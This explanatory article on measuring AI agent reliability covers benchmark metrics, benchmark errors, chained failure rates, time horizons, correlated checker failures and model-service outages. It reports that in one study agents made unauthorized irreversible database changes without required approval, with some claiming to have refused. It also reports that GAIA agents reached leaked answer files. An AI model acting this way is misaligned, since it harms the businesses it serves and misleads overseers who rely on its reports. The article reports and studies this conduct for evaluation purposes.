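Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, reliability had improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate on GAIA than the models they replaced, but no more reliable.

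Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but vary the order. The order matters more for some actions than for others. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated steps that change the database from steps that don't. On the airline tasks, each additional deviation in a step that changed the database cut the odds of success by up to 92%. The metric for the order of actions weights both kinds of step equally, so a misplaced search lowers the score as much as a misplaced cancellation.

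Newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated. But the most accurate agent on the dashboard had an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence barely separated its successes from its failures. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance for choosing which cases to trust, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An airline passing an agent's doubtful cases to its staff would get little help from most of these ratings.

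Most agents handled tool faults and new formats well, but paraphrases caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that misunderstands a request has fewer ways to go wrong on τ-bench because its set of actions is limited. On GAIA, it may start a completely different web search.

The fault test was probably mild, however. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about 10% of the time, so with faults in 20% of calls, an agent would see an error in only about 2% of all calls.

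Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common safety violation on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but ten of the 15 agents on the dashboard had harm scores of 0.50 or below, which means their violations averaged medium severity or worse.

### Consistent failure, equal weights and a small test

An agent that fails every task every time has an outcome consistency of 1. If it also reports zero confidence, its calibration and Brier scores are perfect. The same agent scores zero on pass^k, which counts only repeated success.

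This affects the actual results. The least accurate agent on the dashboard, at 16.7%, had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that low accuracy made some models more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions. This may also partly explain why they found smaller models to be at least as consistent as larger ones. Their own explanation is that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

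The least accurate agent also had an overall reliability of 0.69, although it failed about five tasks in six. The overall score is therefore not the probability that an agent performs a required function. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this difference and call their metrics a "working operationalization". They argue that the classical definition of reliability doesn't yet transfer to agents, because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure and agents may face requests that no designer listed.

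The researchers accept that the equal weights are also a choice, and the ranking depends on them. The first-ranked agent has the highest predictability score, and the second-ranked agent has the highest consistency score. The seventh-ranked agent has the highest robustness score, although it gets only about half of its tasks right. More consistency is also not always better. A company might want the same refund decision every time, but it would not have much use for a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas.

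The τ-bench results also come from only 26 tasks. If an agent solves 80% of them, the standard error of that figure as an estimate of its success rate on similar tasks could be about 8 percentage points. Running the same 26 tasks more often would give a better estimate of consistency, but it would not show how the agent handles other requests.

### Wrong answer keys and newer versions

Rabanser and colleagues used 26 tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the original 50. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the errors included incorrect answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions.

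Such errors distort some measures more than others. Suppose an agent handles ten tasks correctly on every run and always reports 95% confidence. If two answer keys are wrong, its recorded accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, and its calibration error rises from 5 to 15 percentage points, making it look overconfident. Its outcome consistency remains 1, because it is marked as failing the same two tasks on each run.

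Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the original 50 tasks with the cleaned set. Accuracy was much higher on the cleaned set, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could find the answers. An answer file was in a folder that agents could open, file paths revealed the test's name, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the test. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version.

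Researchers can also test the grading program itself. *Veritas* (2026) did this for 146 airline and banking tasks from a later version of τ-bench, deriving sets of candidate solutions from each task's reference actions and running them through the official check. It also tested Terminal-Bench, a separate benchmark, and found that the reference solution failed the benchmark's own tests on 22 of 66 tasks, at least in the researchers' set-up.

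Sierra has revised τ-bench twice. In τ²-bench, released in June 2025, the agent must guide a customer who also helps solve the problem. τ³-bench, released in March 2026, added tests of searching internal company documents and handling live voice calls, and corrected errors in existing tasks. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks across airline, retail, telecom and banking.

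Scores can depend heavily on operating conditions. *τ-Voice* found that voice agents kept only 30–45% of text agents' capability when calls included background noise and varied accents. Another extension, *τ-Multilingual* (2026), tests voice agents in several languages.

Published scores for the newer versions need the same care. In November 2026, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page ranked GPT-5.1 first on the airline tasks, at 80.0%. But OpenRouter directs requests to companies that host AI models, and it uses the test to compare those hosts. It chose a test on which most models do well, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model is most capable.

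### Judging safety from a transcript

Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation that an AI judge can miss violations or report false ones. Their harm metric also depends on how they convert the judge's ratings. The judge, GPT-4o, rated severity from 0 to 10. Its instructions described 6 to 8 as "high" and gave exposure of personal data as an example, but the harm metric counts that range as medium, at half the weight of the top category.

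*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), a preprint, measured damage without an AI judge in 2,128 runs of nine models on 20 tasks in simulated business software. After each run, a program compared the whole database with its starting state and looked for irreversible changes that the agent had no authority to make. τ-bench's pass-or-fail check doesn't separate such damage from an ordinary failure to complete the task.

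In one task, an agent had to wait for a review board's approval before making a change. At least one model from each of the six families tested went ahead without approval on some runs. Models from one family made the change while stating that they had refused to, so a judge who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

### Whether better models make the metrics unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues accept that all these metrics would be redundant for an agent that is always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could safely claim full confidence. But they point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and they expect researchers to keep designing harder tests as models improve. Until accuracy is perfect, two agents with the same success rate can fail in different ways.

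Three agents on the dashboard had accuracies between 79% and 80%, but one violated a safety constraint in 6% of tasks and another in 1%. The three agents' consistency scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.84.

The overall score supports it less well. Across the 15 agents, the overall score has a correlation of about 0.92 with accuracy (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), compared with only about 0.43 for outcome consistency alone. Much of the difference comes from the Brier score, which depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every answer scores 0.83 on this metric if it is right 80% of the time and 0.35 if it is right 20% of the time, although its confidence ratings don't distinguish good answers from bad ones in either case. A buyer who already knows an agent's accuracy will therefore learn more from the separate metrics than from the overall score.

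Khurdi's results also suggest that greater capability helps but doesn't remove the need for repeated tests. The smallest model caused damage on 7 of the 20 tasks, and the most capable, Claude Opus 4.6, did so on one. Khurdi cautions that the models also differed in family and training, so capability may not be the cause. On that one task, Opus made the unauthorized change in 5 of 32 runs, or 16%. At that rate, a single test run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and five runs would miss it 43% of the time. A company would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

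## Chains of steps and agents, and when reliabilities can be multiplied

An invoice passes through several steps before it is paid. A company may know how often each step works but not how often they all work on the same invoice. The usual way to estimate this is to multiply the steps' success rates. Suppose the software reads an invoice correctly 95% of the time, matches it to the right purchase order 97% of the time and submits the payment properly 99% of the time. The product is about 91%, so roughly 175 of the day's 2,000 invoices would go wrong in at least one step.

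If all *n* steps have to succeed and each does so with probability *p*, the product rule gives

probability that the whole chain succeeds = *p*ⁿ

The formula looks like the one for pass^k, but the exponent is the number of steps in one task instead of the number of attempts at the same task. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, all ten succeed only 35% of the time. For all ten to succeed 90% of the time, each must succeed about 99% of the time. With 100 steps, each must succeed about 99.9% of the time.

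Multiplying separate success rates is only correct if the steps are independent. The chance that two steps both succeed is always the first step's success rate times the second step's success rate *on cases where the first succeeded*. Suppose matching works for 99% of correctly read invoices but only 59% of misread ones. A test of matching on all invoices would give 97%, but the product should use 99%, which raises the result for the whole chain from 91% to 93%.

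### Order calls at three clinics

*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) reports on a workflow system that ran at three clinics during 2025. Each of its 8,728 runs made one call to the clinic's electronic health record system to create an order, and the researchers counted the run as complete if that call succeeded. The call succeeded in 97.08% of runs. By the product rule, a workflow with five such calls would succeed about 86% of the time, and one with ten about 74%.

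These projections are illustrations, since no run in the pilot had more than one counted call. Morris and colleagues also warn that real failures are often correlated. The table uses their figures for each clinic to show how much correlation could matter. It applies the product rule within each clinic and then averages the results, weighted by number of runs.

| Clinic | Runs | One call | Five calls | Ten calls |
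|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemedicine practice | 6,987 | 98.96% | 95% | 90% |
| Family practice | 102 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clinic in a larger organization | 1,639 | 88.90% | 56% | 31% |
| Average of the clinics' results | 8,728 | 97.08% | 88% | 79% |
| Product of the overall rate | 8,728 | 97.08% | 86% | 74% |

The last two rows differ because when the first call fails, the patient is probably at the third clinic, where the next call is also more likely to fail. Failures therefore cluster in the same runs, and more runs have no failures at all.

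The true clustering was probably stronger, because one common cause of failure was that a clinician lacked permission to place orders in a particular department, which would make every call for that clinician fail. If all the failures were of this kind, ten calls would all succeed about as often as a single call, or 97% of the time. This would not reassure the third clinic, where ten independent calls would all succeed in fewer than a third of runs.

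### Success over longer tasks

Counting steps is harder when an agent chooses its own steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research organization METR, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which it is expected to succeed 50% and 80% of the time. The original test had 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning.

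Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the results. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by human working time. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive substance. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* the length of the task,

probability of success = 0.5^(*t* / *h*)

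This model multiplies the chances of success in each minute, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also fixes the ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. But METR found that the 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so the ratios tended to fall below 0.32.

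Claude Opus 4.5 deviated much further from a constant failure rate. On the original tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. A company that assumed a constant rate and extrapolated from the 50% horizon would expect about 6 failures in 100 tasks of 27 minutes each, rather than the estimated 20.

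METR has since switched to a revised set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

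### A falling failure rate or a mixture of tasks

The mismatch for Opus 4.5 is evidence against a single constant failure rate across all the tasks. It doesn't show what should replace it.

One possibility is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve:

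probability of success = 0.5^((*t* / *h*)ᵃ)

This is the constant-rate model when *a* is 1, and the failure rate falls as *t* grows when *a* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was 0.37. An *a* of 0.6 would make the ratio of the horizons 0.15, which still gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 27. Ord found this puzzling and suggested that the data for any single model might be too noisy to explain it.

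A mixture of tasks can also produce the same kind of curve, as at the clinics. Suppose that, at every length, half of all tasks are hard and half are easy. An agent's success rate halves with each hour of work on the hard tasks and with every 20 hours on the easy ones. The failure rate is constant within each task, but the agent's overall 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The failure rate appears to fall because the hard tasks produce many failures even at short lengths, and most of the successes at long lengths are on easy tasks.

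Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length is often consistent with both explanations, however much data goes into it. Many such curves are even compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task.

Running the same task twice can help show whether an agent's failure rate is constant over the course of a task. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. The share of one-hour tasks that the agent solves twice in a row should then equal the share of two-hour tasks that it solves in a single run. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, the second hour is less risky than a repeat of the first, so the agent should solve a larger share of the two-hour tasks.

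Zhao applied this idea to METR's public data and found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the original data, the results counted against both a constant and a falling rate. In the newer data, the same was true for nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people.

The test assumes that a long task is a short one that continues, and that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length. If longer tasks are also harder per minute, the results would look like a rising failure rate. Zhao concludes that researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

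If some kinds of task are much harder than others, a company can send those to its staff, but if agents fail more as they go on, it would do better to break long tasks up. Neither explanation supports quoting a 99% horizon yet. METR had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence, and Ord notes that two curves fit the existing data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

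### Checking and retrying

Failures compound much less if the workflow catches failed steps and retries them. Suppose each step works 90% of the time, a check detects 90% of the failures, and the software retries each detected failure once. The step's success rate rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 98.1%, and ten steps all succeed 83% of the time instead of 35%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used a language model to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model dealt with a single move, and the system collected answers for that move until one was ahead of the others by a set number of votes. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

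Suppose each call is right 99% of the time and, in the worst case, all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong move. Requiring a winning margin of *m* votes then gives an error rate of about (1/99)ᵐ per move. With a margin of three, the error rate is about one in a million, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle is 34%. With a margin of four, the chance rises to 99%. Without voting, it would be practically zero.

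Both calculations assume that each new attempt is independent of earlier ones. That is reasonable when a call failed because the network dropped out, but wrong when a clinician lacks permission to place an order or a model always misreads the same faint digit. More votes from that model would only repeat the mistake. The puzzle was also unusually suitable for repeated attempts, because the researchers gave the model a procedure for choosing moves and the system could settle each move before making the next. By contrast, an agent that retries a payment may pay the supplier twice.

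An error that stays in an agent's working memory is also harder to fix. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

They examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together. In the median run, the original mistake came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the final failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. In 31%, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but the response never removed the error. Going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In many of the others, the fault was in the plan, which the agent would have followed again.

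These figures can't measure how often agents recover from mistakes, because the sample contains only failures. It excludes runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and went on to succeed. Another limitation is that a language model did the classification, although the researchers compared part of it with human labels.

In a chain where any error is fatal, the first error decides the outcome. Most office work allows corrections. For example, somebody can correct a wrong amount at any time before payment. Each step that retains the error leaves fewer chances to correct it. A retained error can also affect other tasks. If an agent stores the wrong bank account for a supplier on Monday, it may get every invoice from that supplier wrong for the rest of the week.

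### Two copies of one model

Companies often use one AI agent to check another. If both run on the same model, they may miss the same errors. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two agents fail on the same job. They ran 18,000 short retail and finance jobs, such as totalling an order or applying a refund policy. In each job, one agent handed its work to another, and a program tested both agents' outputs against fixed rules.

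The first agent always used the same small model from Mistral. The second agent used that model in 6,000 jobs, a different Mistral model in another 6,000, and a Google model in the remaining 6,000. In the table, overlap is the number of jobs on which both agents failed divided by the number on which at least one failed.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Overlap | Odds ratio |
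|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.5% | 107 |

Measured by the odds ratio, using a different model for the second agent clearly helped, but also switching to a different company made no significant difference. The odds ratio divides the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails by its odds of failing when the first succeeds, so independence would give 1. The overlap was higher with the other company's model than with the second Mistral model, but the second Mistral model was weaker and failed on many jobs that the first agent got right. Those failures lower the overlap without making the model a better check, and the odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences.

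A handoff can create dependence by itself, since bad work from the first agent spoils the second agent's input. But handoffs can't explain all of the dependence, because in another part of the experiment, two copies of the same model worked separately on the same job and their overlap was still 83–85%.

A shared model also can't account for all of the overlap, which was still nearly 80% between models from different companies. Some of the jobs may have been hard for any small model. Two agents can be independent on each job and still often fail together if some jobs are much harder than others, which is also why calls failed together at the third clinic.

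The 90% comes from one preprint that tested narrow conditions. The jobs covered two fields, the models failed on more than a third of the jobs, and changing the model also changed how capable the second agent was. When Bhardwaj and colleagues put a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, in the first position, the two agents failed on 1.7% and 5.9% of jobs, and the overlap was 29%. The second agent was also doing its own part of the job, so an agent whose only task is to look for errors might do better or worse.

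### Chains and redundant checks

Even so, the figure is useful for showing what is at stake. Suppose a writer and a checker each fail on 10% of documents, where the checker fails if it would approve an error. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1%. With an overlap of *v* and a failure rate of *f* for each agent,

probability that both fail = 2*fv* / (1 + *v*)

With an overlap of 90%, this is 9.5%. The checker would then catch about 5 of every 100 errors the writer makes, compared with 90 if their errors were independent.

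The same overlap has the opposite effect when both agents have to succeed. Suppose two agents each do one part of a document, and each succeeds 90% of the time.

| What the workflow needs | If independent | With 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 81% | 89.5% |
| At least one agent succeeds | 99% | 90.5% |

Suppose two agents each fail on 100 of 1,000 documents. If they fail mostly on the same documents, fewer documents contain an error than if their failures were independent, so the product rule underestimates the reliability of a chain. But there are also more documents that both agents get wrong, so the rule overestimates the reliability of a workflow that relies on one agent to make up for the other. If the agents tended to fail on different documents, both errors would be reversed.

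Many workflows combine a chain of steps with checkers, for example five steps in a row with a checker on each. A manager who multiplies all the rates together could underrate the chain and overrate the checkers, and these two errors would not necessarily cancel out.

Dependence between copies also reduces the benefit of voting. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider three copies that each succeed 61% of the time and decide by majority. If the copies failed independently, the majority would be right 66% of the time. With dependence like that in their experiments, they estimate that it would be right about 63% of the time, only about 2 percentage points more than a single copy.

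### Bounds that hold under any dependence

A company that knows only the separate success rates can still calculate the best and worst cases. For *n* components with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds are

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ probability that all succeed ≤ the smallest *p*

The lower bound is 100% minus the sum of the components' failure rates, or zero if that sum exceeds 100%. It describes the worst case, in which no two components fail on the same job.

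If four components each succeed 75% of the time, their success rates add up to 3, so the guaranteed minimum for the whole chain is 3 − 3 = 0. With 100 invoices, the first component might fail on numbers 1 to 25, the second on 26 to 50, the third on 51 to 75 and the fourth on 76 to 100, so that every invoice has an error. If all four instead fail on the same 25 invoices, the other 75 have no errors. The product rule gives 32%, but the separate rates alone allow anything from 0% to 75%.

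The bounds are more informative when components rarely fail. For ten order calls at 97.08%, the floor is 71% and the ceiling is 97%. The product, 74%, is close to the floor, so a manager who used it could be far too pessimistic but only slightly too optimistic. With redundancy, the product could be far too optimistic. For the writer and checker who each fail 10% of the time, the product puts the chance that both fail at 1%, but it could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

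Recording which components succeed on the same jobs narrows the possible range for how often they all succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this for four copies of one model on 717 jobs. From the success rates of single copies and pairs, they could guarantee, at 95% confidence, that all four succeed at least 24.6% of the time. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this minimum to 41.2%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3% of the jobs.

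Another option is to assume a particular form of dependence between components and fit it to the data. However, different forms can match the same rates for individual components and pairs but give different rates for the whole chain. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case in which the fitted model gave a 39% chance that three components would all succeed, when the true chance was 33%. A lower limit that should have been correct 95% of the time was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 jobs and only 1% with 2,000, because more data made the estimate more precise without correcting its error.

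A company that can run the complete workflow on a sample of real jobs can estimate the workflow's success rate without these methods, by counting how many jobs come out right. That count already includes the effect of any dependence between the steps.

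## Faults in a model service and the measures for infrastructure

A success rate measured on a sample of real jobs holds only while the model service behaves as it did during the test. Most companies rent their language model from a provider and reach it over the internet, so they don't control the servers or the software that turns the model's calculations into text. Either can break while the model stays the same. Engineers have long-established measures for when a service stops responding. But a service can also keep responding on time with worse answers, as happened for several weeks in 2025 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

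### Availability, latency and error budgets

When engineers measure availability by time, they often calculate it from two averages:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures, counted here from the end of one repair to the start of the next failure, and MTTR is the mean time to repair. A service that runs for 199 hours between failures and takes an hour to repair is available 99.5% of the time. A service that fails about every 20 hours and recovers in six minutes has the same availability. If a workflow handles 2,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, the hour-long failure would hold up 250 invoices, while the six-minute failure would hold up 25, which the software could retry a little later.

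Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its handbook for engineers who run large services, also describes a request-based measure of availability, which counts only well-formed requests. It can differ from the time-based measure because an outage at three in the morning causes far fewer requests to fail than an equally long one at noon.

Two other standard measures are latency, the time a response takes, and error rate, the share of requests that fail. Google advises against relying on average latency. In its example, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5% of requests take 20 times as long, and an alarm based on the average would miss changes in the slow requests.

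A service-level objective is a target for one of these measures, such as 99.9% availability over 30 days. The error budget is the shortfall that the target allows. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of downtime. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Understanding error budget overspend*, compare the error budget, which a team is free to spend, to a household budget. A team that has already used 40 of its 43 minutes might put off a risky software release until the next month.

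### Services that fail together

Suppose the invoice workflow needs a model service, a document store and a payment system, and each is available 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, all three work 0.995³ = 98.5% of the time. The workflow is then down for almost 11 hours in 30 days, compared with 3.6 hours for each service alone. If the failures are not independent, the workflow's availability could be as high as 99.5%, but hardly lower than 98.5%.

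Dependence matters much more when one service is the backup for another. Two independent services, each available 99.5% of the time, would both be down at once for about one minute in 30 days. But on April 28, 2026, a single incident affected six Anthropic products, including the Claude.ai chat site, the programming tool Claude Code and the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the models. According to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026), the incident lasted from 17:34 to 18:52 UTC. If all 78 minutes count as downtime, they exceed what 99.9% availability allows in a month. A customer who planned to use one of these products as a backup for another could have lost both.

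In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that its API had been up for 99.17% of the previous 90 days. By late August, the reported figure was 99.46%.

| Service | 90 days to June 10, 2026 | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | Equivalent downtime in the later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 98.82% | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |
| Claude API | 99.17% | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| Claude Code | 99.02% | 99.38% | 13.4 hours |

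A 99.9% objective would have allowed 2.2 hours.

Such figures depend heavily on what counts as downtime. Pingoru (2026), an outside monitoring service, counts every hour in which Anthropic had an open incident for Claude.ai, however minor. These hours made up 51% of June and 8% of July, although the number of incidents was nearly the same in both months. A few incidents that stayed open for a long time probably explain the difference. From June to August, Pingoru counted 458 such hours out of 2,208, or 21%, while Anthropic's own figure for almost the same period implies downtime of 0.64%.

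### Three overlapping faults in 2025

None of these measures would have revealed much about the problems that Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes. Users began to complain of worse answers in early August 2025, and Anthropic eventually found three separate faults.

The first fault began on August 5, when the routing software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up these servers for an upcoming feature that let the model accept much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests.

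The second fault came from a configuration mistake made on August 25 on servers that used Google's TPU chips. Language models generate text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each selected according to its probability. The mistake occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors.

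The third fault also involved the choice of tokens. Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in late August because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

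| Fault | Start | Fix or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 | 30 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | 8 |
| Compiler bug, Haiku 3.5 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 | 9 or 10 |
| Compiler bug, Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 | September 12 | 17 or 18 |

The last column is the time to mitigation, which runs from the start of a fault until engineers stop the harm. The figure for the routing error is a minimum, because Anthropic did not finish extending the fix to all of its own platform until September 16. Time to detection runs from the start of a fault until somebody discovers it. Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, roughly three weeks after the first fault began.

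The overall share of requests affected does not show how errors were distributed across users or platforms. About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of messages had been misrouted at random, a user who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of this. But the errors were clustered, because after one request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Clustering concentrates the same number of errors on fewer people and gives each of them a much worse experience. The share of misrouted requests also differed by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

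A misrouted request still got a response, so it would count as a success in the usual availability figures. If Anthropic had counted these requests as failures against a 99.9% objective, the first fault would have used up the error budget eight times as fast as the objective allows, from its first day, and 160 times as fast at its worst.

### Why tests and complaints did not isolate the faults

Anthropic checked new software with benchmarks, safety tests and performance measures, and released it to a small group first. It later concluded that its quality tests had been too noisy and had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

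A fault that affects few requests is very hard to detect from an average pass rate. Suppose a model normally passes 90% of test cases but only 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the overall pass rate falls by 0.24 percentage points. Even an engineer who knew the normal rate exactly would need more than 120,000 test runs for an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 340 runs would be enough. If the engineer sent test cases only to the wrong servers, about a dozen runs would be enough.

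User complaints were hard to interpret for other reasons. The early ones looked like normal variation in feedback. Later, the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and many users had no trouble. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

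Faults that produce error messages are easier to find. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. Automatic monitoring caught 74% of them before a customer reported a problem. Even so, a quarter of the incidents in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of those in May took more than about 49 hours. All 156 incidents came with an error code, most often the one for a general server failure, and only about five involved invalid outputs. A record like this would therefore rarely include faults that made the service's answers worse without producing an error.

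Different people may also be responsible for the two kinds of fault. Google recommends that every service track whether its answers are correct, but says this is usually not the job of the engineers responsible for reliability. Researchers who test agents by injecting faults, as Rabanser and colleagues did, mostly use timeouts and server errors, which an agent can notice. Simpler software can also fail silently, as when child-welfare caseworkers saw wrong risk scores because of a fault.

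### Identical requests with different answers

Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together). The same prompt could therefore work on one request and fail on the next, which made the bug hard to reproduce.

Healthy services can also give different answers to identical requests. Users can usually adjust a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers. They often don't, because computers round numbers. A computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,230 + 4 to 1,230, and adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,230 + 8 to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition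 can still change the result.

A model service can give different answers to the same prompt because the order of addition in the model's calculations can change, which changes the rounding. The order depends mainly on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. A user can't see or control this. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one comes first, and everything the model writes afterward may then differ. The more common explanation is that many parts of a chip work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He disputes this in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), pointing out that a chip gets exactly the same result every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication.

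In the experiment, a large Qwen model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight. After a change that kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

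The change slows the service. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two modified versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the same approach.

This result comes from one prompt with long answers, and a short answer such as an invoice total has fewer places to diverge. Answers that differ in wording can also be equally good. "Queens" and "New York City" can both be correct, for example, because Queens is in New York City. A repeatable answer can still be wrong. For monitoring, the main benefit of repeatability is that any departure from a stored answer would show that something had changed. Without it, engineers have to use statistics to separate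 faults from ordinary variation.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in Anthropic's programming tool and related products. The API was not affected, so customers who tested the model through it would have found nothing wrong.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long waits could make the program seem frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter delays, so the change would have looked like an improvement if judged by latency alone. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the decision after 34 days.

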